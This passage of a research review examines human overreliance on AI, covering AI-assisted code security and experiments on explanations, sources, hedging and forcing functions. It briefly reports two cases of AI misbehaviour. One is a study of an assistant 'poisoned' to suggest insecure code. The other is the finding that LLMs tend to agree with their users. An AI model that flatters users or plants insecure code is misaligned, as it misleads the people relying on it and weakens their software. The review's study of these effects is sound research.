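The larger study, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), had 159 participants, hired through a freelancing platform. They built part of a website with user accounts, using no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security and scored the code on five points, including SQL injection and password storage. More experienced programmers wrote safer code, but access to Gemini made no significant difference. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.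 They also excluded 30 people for using the wrong tools, 23 of them from the Gemini groups, which may have made the groups less comparable.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers do one Java task with Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4o, and another without it. The tasks were to open a secure connection to a server and to get a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox. Copilot greatly helped developers write working code. On the Gmail task, 91% of developers with Copilot succeeded, compared with 45% without it, and those with Copilot took about a third as long.

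None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot, although the developers knew that the researchers would assess security. Because every solution fell short, this overall result can't show that Copilot made insecure code more likely. The counts of particular flaws could have differed between the groups, but they were similar. On the connection task, for example, 18 of 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it allowed outdated security protocols.

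The study also casts doubt on whether AI causes the misplaced confidence. After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked the developers whether they had solved it securely. Across the two tasks combined, about 70% said yes, both with Copilot and without it. Fewer admitted to insecure code with Copilot (3 of 44) than without it (8 of 44), but Copilot's effect on these ratings was not statistically significant. Developers may be overconfident about security whether or not they use an AI assistant.

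An experiment by Oh and colleagues, which Jost and colleagues describe, better isolates whether programmers accept an assistant's flawed code. Among its 30 professionals, those who worked with an assistant "poisoned" to suggest insecure code were more likely to write insecure code. So professionals do accept flawed code from an assistant. Whether AI makes their code less secure overall depends on what they would have written without it, which on these tasks was often just as insecure.

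Both of the 2026 comparisons used chat or completion tools from earlier generations of models. As of December 2026, no controlled study seems to have compared the security of people's work with and without a current coding agent. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code*, write that researchers have no standard method for such comparisons and that the existing findings contradict one another.

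It is also unknown how much AI-written code developers review. Wu and colleagues say that people who leave the implementation to an agent rarely inspect the code, but they give no figure, and there seems to be no good measurement elsewhere. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews with and observation of 15 professional engineers, found that the engineers used to think about security while writing code and now tend to think about it when reviewing what the AI wrote. If they review the code only by running it, as the participant with the signing code did, nobody has thought about security.

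Some of the flaws would have been easy to catch. Only two of the 44 developers in the Copilot study deliberately raised security in their prompts. One of them asked for a security review, received sensible advice and finished without acting on it. When Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved chats, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 outdated protocol settings and 42% of the missing checks on the server's identity. It missed several flaws in the Gmail task completely, so a developer who relied on its review alone would have left them in the code.

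## Microsoft's reviews of causes and remedies

Samir Passi, Mihaela Vorvoreanu and colleagues at Microsoft have published a series of reports on why people skip checks such as security reviews and how better design could encourage those checks.

Microsoft's first review, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Overreliance on AI* (2022), predates ChatGPT. It covers about 60 papers on how overreliance happens, how to measure it and how to reduce it. In 2024, Passi and colleagues added a synthesis of about 50 papers on generative AI, which can be partly right, invent its sources and answer the same question differently each time. In 2025, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues published practical guidance, *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*. It sets three goals for designers, based on obstacles the team had seen in several studies: to give users a realistic idea of what the AI can do and how it fails, to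 signal when an answer needs checking, and to make the checking easier.

These goals are central to Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for product teams. A team first works out what mistakes its AI makes, how hard they are to spot, what harm they could cause and who the users are. It might imagine the headline if things went wrong, such as a company losing millions over faulty AI data. The guide warns that rare mistakes may be harder to detect. Dell'Acqua had the same worry about good AI. The guide covers only output based on a reliable source, such as a company database. Interview notes gave the BCG consultants a similar source, but a programmer often has no document that would reveal a security flaw.

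Microsoft sells the kind of products these reports are about. It has a commercial reason to reduce overreliance, since the framework counts "product abandonment" among the harms, but all three goals assume that people will keep using the AI. Still, the reports warn repeatedly that remedies can backfire, and the framework describes overreliance as an unsolved problem.

### Why people don't check

Generative AI can produce a long, polished draft in seconds, and checking it takes much more work than checking an autocomplete suggestion. Passi and colleagues argue that this effort discourages people from checking, so they judge the draft by its fluency, its length and how quickly it was produced. They then become too confident in it, which gives them even less reason to check.

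Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters also assumes that checking takes effort, but his recruiters skip a check only when the AI is likely to be right. In the Microsoft account, people skip it because the answer looks right. That is a mistake even by the strategy-graded standard, unless polished answers are in fact more likely to be accurate. The account combines findings from separate studies, some in general psychology, and no single experiment in the synthesis tests the whole chain. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, add that LLMs tend to agree with their users, which makes users more willing to accept a wrong answer.

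In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) examined the effort of correcting a mistake. They had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted, and four of those came with a wrong figure. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.

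People who had to type a correction accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66%. The abstract of *Bias in the Loop* published in the Harvard Data Science Review in 2026 doesn't mention that they rejected fewer right figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence or because people were already trying.

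Their knowledge seems to have mattered more. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. This fits what Passi and colleagues expect, which is that experts can check AI output better and novices need more help. Expertise in the job may not be enough, though, since the professional developers missed security flaws.

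The framework also lists high trust in AI as a risk factor. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants a week before the task, and those with a low opinion of AI were more accurate. They caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Being suspicious improves accuracy when four in seven figures are wrong, but with an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same people might do worse than those with a high opinion of AI.

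Overreliance also takes different forms in different kinds of work. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) lists studies suggesting overreliance in programming, law, copywriting, data science, education and design. Passi and colleagues contrast two of them. In one, college students accepted wrong suggestions from Copilot without reviewing them properly. In the other, people writing advertisements stayed close to the LLM's first draft, so their advertisements became more alike. The second case is overreliance only in a loose sense, because no particular advertisement was wrong.

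### The survey of knowledge workers

In a 2025 survey by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, knowledge workers who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) quotes Lev Tankelevitch, a co-author of the survey, as saying that people may review AI output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes. Vecchione, an outside researcher, told Undark that workers might also skip critical thinking because they have a deadline.

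Both comments suggest why the survey can't show that confidence in AI makes people think less. An easy, unimportant task could make a worker trust the AI more and also give them less to think about. Rarely checking the AI's work could also keep people confident, because they would find few mistakes. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change people's confidence experimentally, for example by giving them different information about the AI's accuracy.

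Self-reports can also miss overreliance, because a worker who overlooks a mistake doesn't know there is anything to report. Thinking less is not in itself overreliance, because the worker may have good reason to trust the AI with that task.

### Explanations and sources

An obvious remedy is to have the AI explain its answers so that people can judge the reasoning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 American adults, who each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and made half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

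The first two columns of figures below show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two, calculated from the first two, show how often people would be right if the AI were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time, assuming they responded to each answer in the same way.

| Answer came with | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | People right, 50% AI | People right, 90% AI |
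|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident and less inclined to ask follow-up questions, which is broadly consistent with Microsoft's account of fluent output. Sources worked better because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

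But the best remedy depends on how accurate the AI is. With an AI that is right half the time, sources alone give the best results. If the AI were right 90% of the time, an explanation alone would beat sources alone, and users who accepted every answer would get 90% right, more than with any of the four versions. Kim and colleagues similarly say that sources alone can lower overall accuracy if the AI is much better than its users.

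The high agreement with wrong answers also overstates how much participants relied on the AI. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so many participants would have given the wrong answer without any AI. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, agreement alone can't distinguish them from participants who deferred to the AI. So the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

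Sources can also give false reassurance. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and some said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Those links were real and mostly accurate, but LLMs sometimes produce fake ones. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were still right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who opened links may also have been more careful already.

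Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Agreement was 70% with these explanations and 83% with consistent wrong ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions, but this would not help with wrong answers that are consistent.

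### Background information and opposing arguments

Two experiments from 2023 tested ways to make explanations more useful for checking. Both used AI systems that are now far out of date, and their participants were online workers.

Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, gave 95 people questions that they could answer only by combining two texts. One question asked for the non-Swedish actress in a film. The AI, a small language model called BERT, named Alicia Vikander, and the text shown with the answer did not mention that she is Swedish. Participants who also received a second text with the missing fact agreed with 47% of the wrong answers, compared with 61% for those who did not. Both groups accepted about 88% of the right answers.

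Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which could be chance (p = 0.14). People given the background were also more confident in their wrong judgements (3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.6), but this difference was not significant at the paper's corrected threshold. The Microsoft synthesis describes this as confidence rising even when the explanations are incorrect, but these were incorrect judgements made by people who had accurate background.

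The background in that comparison was also ideal, because human annotators had identified the text each question needed. Another group sometimes received text that was on topic but unhelpful. People accepted only 74% of the correct answers with those texts, compared with 93% when the text was useful. A product that retrieves the wrong background could therefore cause under-reliance.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people in five groups to judge whether claims were true. One group read a single ChatGPT explanation with its verdict, and another read one ChatGPT argument for the claim and one against it. When the single explanation was wrong, people who read it judged only 35% of claims correctly, and seeing both arguments raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. When the single explanation was right, seeing both arguments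 instead lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%.

The single explanations were right 78% of the time, so for every 100 claims, adding the second argument would prevent about four wrong judgements and cause about 11. ChatGPT also had to argue against true claims, and did so fluently. For example, it disputed the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by saying that Neptune has 14, which supports the claim. A third group read Wikipedia passages instead and did about as well as the group with single explanations, but took two and a half times as long.

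### Expressions of doubt and highlighting

An AI can also express uncertainty. Passi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an LLM began some answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". These phrases reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. People became more accurate, but they took longer and had less confidence in the system.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an LLM's answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's" and 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". People are therefore likely to reject right answers that an LLM hedges and accept wrong ones that it states confidently. Passi and colleagues warn that an LLM's stated certainty is a poor guide to whether it is right. Numbers may work better than phrases, since more precise probabilities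 helped people in the newer experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

In a long answer or a program, the AI can instead mark the doubtful parts. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared two ways of doing this with 30 programmers, who corrected faulty code from OpenAI's Codex. Marking the words and symbols that Codex had been least likely to generate was no better than marking nothing. A model may give a function's name a low probability because many other names would do equally well. Marking the parts that a programmer was most likely to change helped people finish sooner and make more targeted edits.

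The second method had an unusual advantage because the researchers had already watched other programmers correct the same code and marked what they changed. A real product would have to predict the edits to new code. If it learned from programmers' past edits, it would also repeat their oversights. Developers rarely fix an insecure line that works, so the tool would leave that line unmarked, which might make the line look safer than before.

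Marking unlikely words did help in another study Passi and colleagues describe, in which people used an LLM to research cars. It more than doubled their accuracy when the LLM was wrong. A low probability may have been more informative in this study because a number in a factual answer has fewer acceptable alternatives than a function's name.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions, such as delays, confirmation boxes and questions, interrupt users to make them think before they accept an answer. For example, if an LLM's answer states that technology stocks give the highest returns, the software might display a question about when they would not. Passi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which AI-generated questions helped people spot faulty logic. They also count an AI's criticism of its own output as a forcing function, citing a study in which it helped people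 find 50% more mistakes in summaries.

These interruptions take time, and people who see more mistakes may think less of the whole output and reject parts that are right. Some of the evidence also comes from research on traditional AI rather than generative AI. In a talk on the subject, Kim puts a 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing functions in that category.

"Bias in the Loop" suggests that it matters whether designers add extra effort to accepting or to rejecting an answer. People who rejected a figure had to type a correction, which made accepting it easier. A confirmation box for accepting an answer would have the opposite effect, though it might also lead people to reject more correct answers.

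The experiment also raises a doubt about Microsoft's first design goal, giving people a realistic idea of what the AI can do. Passi and colleagues report that people form a lasting impression of an AI early. But when Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, it made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. People may need to be told about the early mistakes, since those who missed them could not learn from them.

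### Tests on professionals

Of the experiments described here, only the one on highlighting code clearly tested professionals on tasks similar to their own work. Its participants were employees of a large technology company, but they did short exercises from a job-interview practice website. Kim, Goyal, Si and Beck all recruited people online, mostly for questions outside their expertise. The BCG experiment also tested a remedy on professionals, but giving them an overview of how to prompt GPT-4 failed to protect them. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published controlled test of explanations, expressions of doubt or forcing functions on professionals doing their real work with an LLM.

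Professionals might respond better, because they can judge an explanation or a source that means little to a layperson. They might also respond worse, because they could tire of the warnings. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that ten tables may be too few to show the effects of fatigue, and someone who uses an assistant all day could see more warnings in a week than their participants saw tables. By the end of the month, that person may click a confirmation box without reading it, even if it made them think on the first day.
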